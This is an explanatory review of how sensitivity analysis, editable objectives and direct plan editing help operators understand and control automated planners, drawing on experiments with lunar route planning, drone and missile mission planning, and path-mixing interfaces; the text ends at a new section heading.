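# Sensitivity analysis, editable objectives and plan editing as ways to make automated planners transparent

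## What automated planners do and why operators find them opaque

An automated planner is software that produces a route, a schedule or a sequence of actions to meet stated goals. Delivery firms use planners to order their stops, factories to sequence production, and armed forces and space agencies to route vehicles and assign tasks. The operator, who supervises the planner, accepts, rejects or changes its plan, often without knowing which factors the software took into account.

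Researchers have tried three tools to help operators understand and control planners. Sensitivity analysis lets the operator change an input, a constraint or part of a plan and see how much the result changes. An editable objective lets the operator change what the planner is meant to achieve. Direct plan modification lets the operator edit the plan itself, for example by moving a waypoint or reassigning a task.

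### From goals to a plan

A planner needs a description of the situation and a way to tell good plans from bad ones. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2018) describes the mathematical form this usually takes. Constraints determine which plans are valid, such as a rule that no driver works more than eight hours. An objective function is a formula that scores how good each valid plan is. The solver, a program inside the planner, then searches for the valid plan with the best score it can find.

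Speed is a large part of the appeal of automated planners. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy cite a comparison in which expert maritime planners took minutes to solve a simple path problem that an algorithm solved in seconds.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. A dispatcher has to send a van of medical supplies to a clinic. Route A takes 30 minutes, with a 0.20 probability that the van gets stuck. Route B takes 40 minutes, with a probability of 0.05. The planner scores each route by the formula

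cost = time + w × risk

and recommends the route with the lower cost. Here w is a weight, a number that fixes how much one quantity counts in the objective function. In this case it is the number of minutes the formula charges for a stuck van. At w = 50, route A costs 30 + 50 × 0.20 = 40 and route B costs 40 + 50 × 0.05 = 42.5, so the planner recommends A. The dispatcher sees a line on a map, perhaps with the figure 40 beside it.

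### Brittleness

The formula includes only time and risk. If the dispatcher knows that route A is badly potholed and the van is carrying glass vials, the formula cannot account for either. The planner still returns route A with the same score, and its output does not show that these factors were left out.

Researchers call this weakness brittleness. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) attributes it to designers' inability to anticipate every scenario in which people will use a system. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) notes that an optimisation algorithm's objective function can include only the quantifiable variables that its designers judged critical. Designers also usually fix the weights of these variables in advance, so a planner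 can use the right variables and still rank plans by outdated priorities.

Better engineering only partly solves this problem. Clare and colleagues describe a team that built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network, where no schedule could satisfy every request. Users picked the plan they thought best despite its violations, then repaired it by hand. The team concluded that a formula written beforehand could hardly capture a person's complete objective, because people probably do not weigh factors linearly and the algorithm lacks some of the necessary information.

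The usual remedy, as Smith and colleagues observed, is to keep a person in the loop as a "safety valve". This is demanding, because the dispatcher can correct for the missing potholes only by noticing that the planner left them out, which requires knowing roughly which factors it includes.

### Opacity

A finished plan shows little of how the solver arrived at it. The operator sees neither the search nor the alternatives it rejected, so they cannot tell whether a rejected route was much worse than the chosen one or only slightly worse.

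Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, point out that most planners make each choice by a specific, repeatable mechanism that their programmers understand. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, describe modern optimisation software as often non-deterministic, with an internal representation that even experts find hard to follow. The two accounts concern somewhat different kinds of software, but the difference hardly matters to the operator. Many planners choose actions that reduce an estimated distance to the goal, and Fox and colleagues note that "because it got me closer to the goal" does not answer anyone who asks why the planner did something. They add that the results of linear programming are also hard to explain without an appeal to authority, although mathematicians have understood the method thoroughly for decades.

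Sometimes the reason for an action lies in a distant part of the plan. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to prepare for the evening peak, when demand would be too heavy for the network to be reconfigured. An engineer looking only at the afternoon would have seen no need for the step and could reasonably have taken it for a mistake.

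Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, distinguishes between the real world, the engineer's model of it inside the automation, and the operator's own model, all of which can differ. Automation is brittle when the engineer's model differs from the real world, and opaque when it differs from the operator's model. An operator who doesn't understand the engineer's model will have trouble noticing where it fails to match the world.

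Liu and colleagues observe that users may find it hard to know whether a solution is the best possible, but can readily judge whether one solution is better than another, at least when the objective is well defined. Sensitivity analysis, editable objectives and plan editing all depend on this ability to compare solutions.

### The three tools applied to two routes

For the dispatcher, sensitivity analysis means trying other values of w. Each trial is a what-if query, a single change that the planner evaluates before anyone commits to it.

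| Weight w | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Recommended route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 42.5 | A |
| about 67 | 43.3 | 43.3 | Tie |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | B |

The recommendation changes where 30 + 0.20w = 40 + 0.05w, which gives w = 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67. Route B is therefore the better choice if a stuck van means a delay of more than 67 minutes. A dispatcher who knows that the tow truck takes two hours can tell that the planner's setting is wrong.

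The other inputs also have flip points. With w left at 50, route B becomes the better choice if route A takes more than 32.5 minutes or its risk exceeds 0.25. The original recommendation was therefore close to a tie, and three more minutes of traffic would have reversed it. Cummings and colleagues list uses of sensitivity analysis that match these trials: testing how robust an optimal solution is, examining suboptimal solutions, and finding which variables affect the result most.

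An editable objective goes further, because the dispatcher's new value also applies to every later trip. The dispatcher works out that a stuck van loses two hours and sets w to 120. The planner now recommends B, which has the lower objective value (46 against 54).

With direct plan modification, the dispatcher leaves w alone and chooses route B. At w = 50, the planner gives B an objective value of 42.5, which is 2.5 worse than route A's. The dispatcher may well decide that keeping the vials unbroken is worth 2.5 minutes. Of the three tools, only this one lets the dispatcher act on a consideration that the formula omits entirely, but the change applies to a single trip, so the planner will recommend A again tomorrow.

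Editing becomes more complicated when a plan has many steps and the planner has to rebuild the rest around the operator's change. Fox and colleagues propose running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the operator's action and replanning from there. They note that the planner may then just undo the action, for example by sending the van along route B and turning it round at the first junction. Forbidding an immediate return does not stop the planner from rejoining its original plan several steps later. In that case, they suggest, the explanation can give the cost of both versions.

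The tools can share one interface, as they did in a scheduler for unmanned vehicles that Clare and colleagues tested.

### Learning a planner by acting on it

These tools rest on the idea that people can learn how a system behaves, without seeing its code, by changing something and watching what happens. Cummings and colleagues make this argument for sensitivity analysis. Someone who alters a path, checks its cost and tries again is learning how to optimise the path, and may come to better understand how the inputs affect the solution. They propose such tools to guard against inappropriate dependence on automation, but found that designers had given the tools little attention.

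An editable objective also shows operators which factors the planner counts. If the only sliders are "time" and "risk", the dispatcher can see that road surface plays no part. Clare and colleagues expected that control over the objective would help operators maintain situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. But they also cite an earlier study of scheduling for unmanned aircraft in which operators thought less about numerical optimisation than about overall goals and tactics. Such operators need a weight of 67 translated into minutes of delay before they can understand it.

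Direct modification suits the way people ask about plans. Fox and colleagues suggest that people who ask "why did you do that?" often mean that they would have done something else. The user study in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) supports this, as the vast majority of questions that people asked about plans in three small planning problems had the form "why A rather than B?" The proposed method forces B into the plan, solves the problem again and presents the two plans for comparison. A web-based tool in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses the same replanning approach and lets users pick from a collection of such questions.

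How well an operator understands a planner from what-if queries depends on which ones they try. With two routes and one weight, they only need to find the value at which the planner switches routes. But a real planner may choose among millions of plans, and a few queries can leave an operator with a confident but wrong idea of how it behaves.

Exploration also takes time. *Explaining decision making algorithms through UI* (2019) reports an online experiment in which 199 participants used different interfaces that explained a university admissions algorithm. Interactive explanations improved comprehension more than explanations of the algorithm's inner workings did, but they took longer. Admissions decisions are not plans, so the result applies only loosely to planners, but it supports the claim that people can come to understand an algorithm by manipulating it.

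### Transparency by display

Transparency is the degree to which an operator can tell what the planner is doing, why, and what will follow. A designer can also improve it by displaying this information, without giving the operator anything to manipulate. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out a widely used scheme with three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, and level 3 adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. For the van, a level 1 display would show route A. Level 2 would add that A is ten minutes faster and that the planner counts a stuck van as 50 minutes, and level 3 would add the arrival time and the one-in-five chance of getting stuck.

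A display takes less effort for a busy operator to use than an interactive tool. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when the operator is in a hurry. But the designer has to decide in advance which reasons to show, so a display won't include a message about potholes if the designer never thought of them. An interactive tool lets operators choose the question, but they have to think of it themselves.

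The two approaches overlap. Chen and colleagues themselves cite a description of transparency that includes letting operators redirect the system and compare solutions in a "what if" mode. It still helps to distinguish the approaches when reading experiments, because when an interface offers both, it is hard to tell which one changed the operator's mind.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Designers often justify this work by saying that it will build trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a plan without checking it. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. A dispatcher with ten seconds to decide may accept a route from a planner they distrust, and one who trusts the planner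 may still work by hand because setting it up is too much trouble. Operators' confidence in their own ability also affects reliance. Because a measure of one cannot stand in for the other, researchers usually measure trust with rating scales and reliance by recording what operators do.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. People over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities and distrust it when their trust falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-trusted an automated navigation system and failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

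According to Lee and See, trust draws on information about performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Distrust also sustains itself, because people do not use a system they distrust and so see little of what it can do. A what-if query can break this cycle by letting the dispatcher see how the planner responds to a dozen cases without sending out a van.

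Whether transparency should increase trust depends on how reliable the planner is. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a clearer view of an unreliable system should lower it. Work on explainable planning has not always followed this advice. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018), for instance, recommends letting users compare their own alternatives with the planner's choice to increase their confidence in the planner and give them evidence for accepting or rejecting plans, but if the planner is poor, that evidence should lower their confidence.

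To test whether a tool helps operators judge planners, an experimenter has to vary the planner's quality and check whether trust changes with it. For example, operators might give both a good planner and a poor one a trust rating of 50 out of 100. A display that raises both ratings to 70 does not help operators tell the planners apart, and it increases their trust in the poor one. A tool that moves the good planner to 75 and the poor one to 25 leaves average trust unchanged but makes it far more accurate. In an experiment with only a competent planner, trust would rise in both cases, so the experimenter could not tell whether operators would have spotted a bad plan.

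## Changing a lunar walking route and watching the cost

Two Apollo 14 astronauts set out on foot for the rim of the Moon's Cone Crater with only a paper map. They lost track of their position, the climb wore them out, and they needed extra rest stops. The astronauts gave up on reaching the rim so that they could finish their other tasks (Marquez and Cummings, 2008, *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*).

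Márquez (2007), in *Human-Automation Collaboration*, describes PATH (Planetary Aid for Traversing Humans), a prototype planner for lunar walks. A user draws a route on a map of the area around Cone Crater, changes it and sees how the cost changes. Cummings and colleagues used PATH in an experiment with 34 participants, mostly graduate students, to study how people improve a route under time pressure when software does the calculations.

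### The argument for adjusting routes by hand

Cummings and colleagues start with how people plan routes without help. A person with a paper map considers the terrain and goals, sketches a first route, then adjusts it or tries another until one seems good enough. This trial and error is the sensitivity analysis they expect people to learn from.

Software that delivers a finished route lets people accept it without changing it and watching the cost. Marquez and Cummings cite an experiment in which some pilots accepted a pre-loaded emergency flight path without improving it, although it was not the best available. In another, participants changed their routes less often when the software gave them more help.

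The proposed remedy is to have the software calculate costs while the person keeps making and testing changes. This should make people less likely to rely on the software when it is wrong, but Cummings and colleagues found little earlier evidence for this beyond some studies of interactive vehicle routing.

### What PATH did and what the participant did

Each trial gave the participant a start, a goal and an area that the route had to pass through. Black patches marked ground too steep for an astronaut in a bulky suit. The participant clicked on the map to place every waypoint, and PATH joined the waypoints with straight lines. It then calculated the route's total cost and displayed it as a number and a bar, with graphs of cost and elevation along the route.

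The participant could then move, add or delete waypoints, and PATH would recalculate the cost. PATH could show up to three routes at once for comparison. The participant decided when to stop and which route to submit.

PATH could calculate a lowest-cost route, which the experimenters used for scoring, but it never proposed a route to participants in this experiment. Participants had a calculator and could edit their plan, but they could not change the cost formula. The only automation they could rely on too much was the cost information on the screen, whereas the pilots who accepted a flawed flight path had relied too much on a proposed plan.

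### Four ways to score a walk

The experimenters used four cost functions, which are objective functions that the participant tries to minimize. Each one builds on the one before.

- **Distance** is the length of the route around the obstacles.
- **Time** is distance divided by walking speed, which depends on the slope. Márquez based the speeds on data from Apollo 14, with a maximum of 1.6 metres per second on flat ground.
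- **Metabolic cost** is the energy the astronaut uses. It multiplies time by a rate of energy use that depends on speed, slope, body mass and lunar gravity.
- **Exploration cost** multiplies metabolic cost by a penalty for bad light. Walking towards the sun causes glare, and walking directly away from it makes shadows misleading.

The light penalty is

1 + ½ (cos 2θ + 2)(cos 2φ + 2)

where θ is the horizontal angle between the sun and the direction of travel, and φ is the sun's elevation relative to the slope. The penalty is smallest, at 1.5, when the sun is high and to the walker's side. At its largest it is 5.5. Few people could work this out in their heads while looking at a map, and Cummings and colleagues expected performance to fall as the formulas grew more complex.

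### Three maps and a faulty model

Participants also saw different maps. One group had ordinary elevation contours, a second had a coloured map, and a third had the coloured map with contour lines on top.

PATH coloured the map by calculating the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from every point on it. Yellow meant a low remaining cost and purple a high one. The map therefore showed much of the planner's reasoning, and the researchers expected it to help most with the complicated formulas.

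After a practice trial, every participant completed one trial with each formula, in order of complexity. They then repeated the time and exploration trials in what the researchers called a degraded condition. The experimenters told them that "something is wrong with the cost functions" and showed them graphs of how the expected and observed costs differed on various slopes. An astronaut would face a similar situation if oxygen were running down faster than the planner predicted. The start and goal stayed the same, but the experimenters had rotated the map to disguise this.

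This design warns people that the planner is faulty, so it tests whether they can work with a faulty planner but not whether they can detect the fault. The dispatcher whose planner doesn't account for potholes gets no such warning.

### How close people came to the best route

Cummings and colleagues divided the cost of each submitted route by the cost of the best one, so a score of 1.03 means the submitted route's cost was 3% higher.

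| Formula and model | Cost relative to best route | Average improvement from first to final route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, accurate | 1.03 | – |
| Time, accurate | 1.26 | 27% |
| Time, faulty | 1.22 | 12% |
| Exploration, accurate | 1.065 | 3% |
| Exploration, faulty | 1.105 | 1.5% |

Participants came within a few percent of the best route under the most complicated formula but did far worse under the second simplest. They took longest with the time formula. Márquez, who reports the same experiment, gives a metabolic score of 1.07, close to the exploration score.

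The thesis gives a much higher figure for time, 1.60 with the accurate model and 1.53 with the faulty one. Its most accurate participant was still 26% above the best route, the same as the average in the later paper. The two works must have scored this condition differently, so the size of the time error is uncertain. In both, time is the worst by a wide margin.

The type of map made no overall difference to the scores. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had generally looked for a short route whichever map they had. This may help explain the good exploration scores. Márquez measured the length of every submitted route and found that the exploration routes were closer to the shortest possible than the time or metabolic ones. If a short route also has a low cost, a person can score well without understanding the formula.

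According to the click records, participants also rarely used the test trials to open the PATH tab that listed the cost functions, even after hearing that the functions were wrong. They had studied the formulas in a tutorial, so they may not have needed a reminder. Still, a good score in this experiment is weak evidence that someone understood how PATH calculated costs.

### Local changes and whole new routes

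About three quarters of the participants used local sensitivity analysis, drawing one or two routes and then adjusting individual waypoints. The rest used global sensitivity analysis, drawing entirely new routes and comparing them with the first.

If a participant makes a local change, such as moving one waypoint, and the cost drops, they know what made the difference. But small adjustments to a route that passes north of a crater may never reveal that a route to the south has a lower cost. Trying a new route can reveal this, although it changes so much at once that the participant may not know why the cost fell.

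Cummings and colleagues found no difference in performance between the strategies and concluded that they were equally effective. But Márquez counted only eight people who preferred whole routes, and they had chosen that strategy themselves, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable advantage for either strategy.

More editing did not reliably produce better routes either. Márquez found no correlation between the time people spent on a trial and the error in their final route. Among the people with the best combinations of speed and accuracy under the time formula, the more accurate ones spent more of their time editing, but this group had only three people.

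### Why time was the hardest formula

Cummings and colleagues attribute the poor results to the time cost's sensitivity to small changes. In one example, a slight adjustment to a route changed its time cost by 26%, while a larger adjustment to the same route changed its exploration cost by only 2.6%, which was barely visible on the graph. They call a cost function "overly-salient" when small edits produce large movements on the display.

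Moving a waypoint off a small hill can save a lot of time but little energy, because of how Márquez's model calculates each. An astronaut who leaves flat ground for a 10-degree climb slows from 1.6 to about 0.24 metres per second, so each metre takes more than six times as long. But walking more slowly uses less energy per second, so for an 80-kilogram astronaut the energy needed per metre does not quite double.

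On this account, participants kept making small corrections in response to the jumping graph, and under time pressure much of that effort was wasted. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Under the time formula, participants with the coloured map spent 43% of their time editing, compared with 24% for those with contours alone, but their routes were no better.

The formulas themselves may explain the difference in scores more simply. If a misplaced waypoint adds 26% to the cost under one formula and 2.6% under another, equally careful people will get worse scores under the first, whatever the display looks like. Participants' first routes under the time formula were poor, and editing improved them by 27% on average, the largest gain in the experiment, but that hardly proves the display misled them.

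All participants saw the same kind of cost graph, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the formula. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to study the graph, and they leave open how best to draw it. Researchers could test the display's effect by rescaling the graph for half the participants, so that the same edit looked equally large under every formula, and checking whether their routes improved.

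Under either explanation, a large change in the displayed cost means that the cost is sensitive to an edit. The operator cannot tell from this how far the route still is from the best one, or whether another five minutes of editing would be worthwhile.

### Editing with a model known to be wrong

With the accurate model, only 2% of submitted routes were worse than the participant's first attempt. With the faulty model, 6 of the 34 participants submitted a worse route under the time formula and 12 did so under exploration. On average, the time routes were 17% worse and the exploration routes 3% worse.

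A basic limit of sensitivity analysis is that a what-if query only shows how the planner's model responds to a change. If the model is wrong, an operator may make an edit that lowers the displayed cost but raises the real one.

Márquez also compared the route each person submitted with the best one they had found before submitting. The gap was about seven times as large when the model was faulty. Participants often found a better route than the one they submitted but moved on from it because they could no longer tell which was better.

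Average scores worsened less than these cases might suggest. Exploration errors rose, but time errors did not. Practice may have masked some of the faults' effect, since the faulty trials always came last and reused the starts and goals from earlier trials.

Márquez had expected participants to spend a larger share of their time testing changes once they were warned that the costs were unreliable, but they did not. However, several participants with the coloured map said that they had switched their attention to the elevation graph and tried to keep the route flat, which was sensible because the elevations did not depend on the faulty cost formulas.

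Cummings and colleagues had expected people with only the coloured map to rely on it too much when its underlying model was wrong. Instead, that group's time errors fell in the faulty condition, while the time errors of people with only contours did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that even vague information about a tool's accuracy can lead operators to look for other evidence.

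The change of strategy is the closest the experiment comes to showing calibrated reliance, and it seems to have come from the experimenters' warning. Nothing suggests that participants discovered the fault by editing routes. Every participant had the editing tool, so the experiment cannot show whether the tool made people more alert to errors or helped them understand the planner better.

The experimenters did not ask participants to rate their trust in PATH. They treated the difference between the first and final routes partly as a measure of confidence, but someone may leave a route unchanged because they trust the displayed cost, are short of time or have run out of ideas.

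### When the software drew most of the route

Marquez and Cummings report an earlier experiment with PATH that did compare manual planning with a more automated version. Its 27 participants tried to find routes with good lighting. One lighting formula used only the sun's elevation relative to the slope, and a harder one added the direction of travel.

In the first two trials, participants placed all the waypoints themselves. In the last two, they chose a single waypoint inside the required area, and PATH calculated the lowest-cost path from the start through that point to the goal. They could still edit the result. After each trial, they answered two questions that tested their situation awareness. One was about what had been on the display, such as the sun's position, and the other was about the cost formula, such as how the cost would change if the sun moved.

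| Measure | Participant placed all waypoints | PATH calculated the path |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, simpler formula | 4.88% | 0.24% |
| Average error, harder formula | 15.53% | 0.25% |
| Average time per trial | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Average correct answers out of four | 3.19 | 2.33 |

The automated version was faster and almost eliminated the errors, but participants knew less about what they had been doing. The proportion who answered at least three questions correctly fell from 81% to 41%.

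They also explored differently with the automated version, seldom moving individual waypoints. They clicked on a new spot in the required area, let PATH draw another route and compared the totals. This was an efficient form of sensitivity analysis, but they learned from each query only which spot gave the lower total and did not have to work out why the route bent where it did.

Marquez and Cummings suggest that awareness scores were lower partly because people could not edit the route manually and partly because they spent less time on the task. The experiment cannot show how much each factor mattered. The manual trials also always came first, because a pilot study had suggested that starting with the automated version would influence how people planned by hand, so participants may have been tired or less attentive by the later trials. The results also combine both types of question, so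 it is unclear whether people had lost track of the sun's position or of how the formula worked.

Marquez and Cummings also describe the results as evidence of automation bias, meaning excessive reliance on computer-generated solutions. But PATH's model was accurate throughout the experiment, and people who accepted its paths got within a fraction of a percent of the best route, so relying on it was the right decision. Lower awareness could make a person less able to catch a bad route, but nobody in the experiment received one.

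Márquez dropped the automated version from the second experiment to concentrate on the map displays, so its participants encountered a faulty model only when they drew the routes themselves. Neither experiment tested the case most important to the argument for sensitivity analysis, in which the software proposes a complete route from a faulty model and nobody has warned the operator.

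## Setting the planner's priorities before a mission

PATH's users could redraw a route as often as they liked, but they could not change the cost function that scored it. Márquez recommended letting them adjust this function and see how the solution changed, as Clare (2010) notes in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Around the same time, other researchers tested military planners whose users set priorities before a mission and had minutes to think about them.

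### Sliders for five goals

Forest and colleagues asked six participants to plan a mission for several drones with the help of an algorithm. The participants knew each target's value and risk in advance. Some of the interfaces had sliders for the weights on five factors: total target value, risk, the percentage of available missiles used, distance and mission time. Participants could judge plans by any of these, but the instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise mission time.

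Participants could try only a small share of the possible slider settings. Each search took 20 to 30 seconds and the whole planning process could take up to 15 minutes, which allows at most 45 searches. Five sliders with only three positions each give 243 combinations.

An interface that did not let participants change the weights produced the best plans when judged only on target value and mission time. But participants gave their highest rating to the interface with the most control over the objective function. Clare reports that they found adjusting the weights intuitive and trusted the automation's solution more.

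Forest and colleagues concluded that participants had probably chosen plans partly for other reasons, such as risk or distance. In discussions afterwards, participants confirmed that they had set their own risk tolerances. For example, one plan might reach every target in 40 minutes by flying past an air-defence site, while another avoids the site and takes 50 minutes. A participant who raises the weight on risk and picks the second plan loses ten minutes on the official score, but a commander might well prefer that plan.

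The scoring also left the sliders little chance to help. If the fixed weights matched the instructions and the solver found the best plan, moving a slider could not raise the score.

Clare takes the result as a sign that automation may be too brittle to account for everything that matters in a complex mission. That is plausible, but the participants may just have been too cautious. Experienced commanders could have helped decide between these explanations by ranking the plans without knowing which interface produced them.

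The trust ratings are just as hard to interpret. Participants put more trust in a planner whose plans were worse by the instructed criteria, which looks like over-trust. But they may have been right to trust it by their own criteria, since it now took their concerns into account. They may also have liked the plans better because they had helped shape them.

A study of six people can show that some users will pursue goals outside their instructions when sliders let them, but not how common this is or how much harm it does. Even if people had no preference between two interfaces, at least five out of six would favour the one with more control in about one in nine such studies. Clare and colleagues add that operators often change their strategies under time pressure, including how they use automation, so the findings may not carry over to changing weights during a mission.

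Thomer (2007) explicitly aimed to calibrate users' trust in an MIT thesis, *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*. Human-guided algorithms let a person steer the search towards their own objectives. Thomer expected that controls and displays designed around trust would give users more insight into the solution process, make their trust better calibrated and lead to better plans.

Participants used the resulting tool to route military aircraft to enemy targets. The design had a significant effect on trust and on the algorithm's performance, and in some cases on the quality of the final plans. But Thomer found that operators who could steer the algorithm still needed more information about it, the solution process and the final solution to calibrate their trust.

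### Ranking criteria instead of weighting them

Setting five numbers is hard for someone who only knows that one goal matters more than another. Bruni and Cummings tested a simpler method on the problem of matching Tomahawk missiles, carried by ships and submarines, with planned missions. Operators chose and ranked the criteria that mattered to them, and the software adjusted the weights to fit the ranking. It then ran a heuristic search, a fast method that usually finds a workable solution but may miss the best one. Operators could edit the result by hand.

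Clare reports no statistical difference in performance between this interface and a more manual one, but operators needed significantly fewer information-processing steps to reach a solution with this interface, which means less workload. *Visualizing operators' cognitive strategies in multivariate optimization* describes a tool that displays such steps after a session. Researchers have applied it to missile planning and lunar walks.

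The experiment involved 20 US Navy personnel, so it could have missed a modest difference in performance. It also included a third interface, which replaced the tables of raw data with graphics and let operators steer the search with only a limited set of criteria. Operators performed significantly worse with this interface than with either of the others. The smaller choice of criteria may have caused this, but so may the lack of raw data tables.

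In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three interfaces on several measures and found that none was clearly the best. They advise designers to weigh benefits and drawbacks, including workload and mission performance.

A ranking is easier to give than a set of weights, but it contains less information. An operator who puts target value first and time second might mean weights of 90% and 10%, or 51% and 49%, and these can lead to different plans. The software has to choose the weights by a rule the operator may not know.

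### A compromise that no weights select

Even an operator who knows exactly what they want may be unable to express it in weights. Suppose a planner scores three plans from 0 to 1 on each of two goals. Plan A scores (1, 0), plan B scores (0, 1), and plan C, a compromise, scores (0.45, 0.45). The planner multiplies each score by that goal's weight and adds the results. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so if the first goal has weight w, the second has weight 1 − w.

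| Weight on first goal | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Selected plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | B |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A or B |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.45 | A |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | A |

No other weights would make plan C score highest. Its score is 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w), which is 0.45 for any w. Plan A scores w and plan B scores 1 − w, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more.

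Plan C is Pareto optimal, which means that no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Someone who needs at least some success on both goals would choose it. But a weighted sum lets a high score on one goal make up for total failure on the other, and plan C's combined score is slightly too low for the planner to select it at any w. If it scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, the planner would select it at any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

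This is a problem for transparency as well as control. An operator who moves the slider from 0.49 to 0.51 sees the plan jump from one extreme to the other. They could reasonably conclude that no compromise exists, even though one does and the formula did not select it.

Other formulas can find plan C. Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, use a robot path planner that starts from an ideal point, which combines the best value for each goal even if no single plan achieves them all. The planner works out how far a plan falls short of the ideal on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and judges the plan by the largest result. In symbols, it looks for the plan x that minimises

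max over k of λₖ |cₖ(x) − zₖ|

where cₖ(x) is the plan's value on goal k, zₖ is the ideal value and λₖ is the weight.

In the example, the ideal is (1, 1). Plans A and B each fall short by 1 on one goal, and plan C falls short by 0.55 on both. With equal weights of 0.5, A and B each score 0.5 and C scores 0.275. Lower scores are better, so C is the best plan. It remains the best for any weight on the first goal between about 0.35 and 0.65.

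### Mixing goals on a palette

Even with a better formula, operators must still turn their intentions into numbers. Miller and colleagues' Playbook, a system for controlling unmanned vehicles, avoided this by offering "plays", each a template for a group of common tasks. Clare thinks a fixed set of plays may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions.

Shaikh and colleagues let users mix goals more freely. Their interface, the Adverb Palette, shows a set of Pareto-optimal paths in grey on a map. Three coloured circles beside the map are labelled "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". A quick path is short, a stealthy one is hard for enemies to see, and a safe one keeps away from obstacles.

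Users mix these colours like paint by dragging them together. Dragging "quickly" and "safely" onto the same spot makes a mixture that is half of each, and the map highlights the matching path. Dragging "quickly" there again makes the mixture two thirds "quickly" and one third "safely". Earlier mixtures stay on the palette, so users can go back and compare their paths.

To match a mixture with a path, the software scores every path on each goal from 0 for the worst in the set to 1 for the best. It treats the mixture h and the path's scores p as arrows and picks the path whose arrow points most nearly in the same direction as the mixture's. The measure is their cosine similarity:

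(h · p) ÷ (|h| |p|)

The similarity equals 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the three plans above, an even mixture of the goals has a similarity of 1 with plan C and 0.71 with A or B. The software would select C whenever the first goal makes up between about 29% and 71% of the mixture.

However, cosine similarity compares proportions and ignores how good a path is overall. If a plan D scoring (0.9, 0.4) were added, an even mixture would still select plan C, although D doubles C's score on the first goal and loses only 0.05 on the second. A user who reads the palette's percentages as ordinary weights will therefore misunderstand the planner. The map offers some protection because it would show plan D in grey, and a user who noticed it could select it by changing the mixture to 60% and 40%.

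### Following a stated preference

*Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) compared the palette with three other interfaces. The first had three sliders whose values always added up to 100, so raising one lowered the others. The second, the prism, was a coloured triangle in which each point stood for a different mixture of priorities. In the third, users placed waypoints to draw their own path, and graphs compared it with the best and worst available paths on each goal.

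The 24 participants, all but one of them university students, watched a 19-minute tutorial and then followed written commands, such as one to find a path that was both quick and safe. The researchers measured accuracy as the cosine similarity between the trade-off in the command and the one the participant selected. They did not tell participants whether their answers were right.

Accuracy was at least 90% with the palette, sliders and prism, with no significant difference between them. Participants took longer to answer with the prism than with the other two, and found it more demanding. Shaikh and Goodrich suggest that people had trouble knowing where to click. Participants ranked the palette first and the sliders second for appeal, ease of use and speed, although the palette's lead in appeal was not statistically significant.

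Drawing a path by hand was slower and less accurate than any of the other methods, and participants liked it least. When drawing, they had to plan the route as well as balance the goals, much as PATH's users did, while the other interfaces showed them finished paths.

Participants could have achieved the high accuracy scores without considering the paths, because someone who read "quick and safe" could mix equal parts of the circles labelled "quickly" and "safely". The study therefore shows that people can enter a preference someone else has stated, but it does not test whether the palette helps them work out their own, which is what Forest and colleagues' participants were doing when they set their risk tolerances.

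Shaikh and Goodrich did not measure trust, and none of their participants used a planner whose costs were wrong. Comparing the grey paths has the same limit as editing a route in PATH, because the planner's own formulas produce all the scores.

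## A scheduler for unmanned vehicles that offered all three tools

Forest and colleagues' participants set their priorities before the mission began, but during a mission vehicles keep moving, new targets appear and commanders change their orders. Researchers at MIT and the company Aurora Flight Sciences built OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned Vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), a scheduler for these conditions. Clare and colleagues adapted it so that a single window offered what-if queries, an editable objective and a way to change the plan. Their experiment used simulated vehicles, but people have used the same displays to control real small aircraft and ground vehicles.

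### One operator and four vehicles

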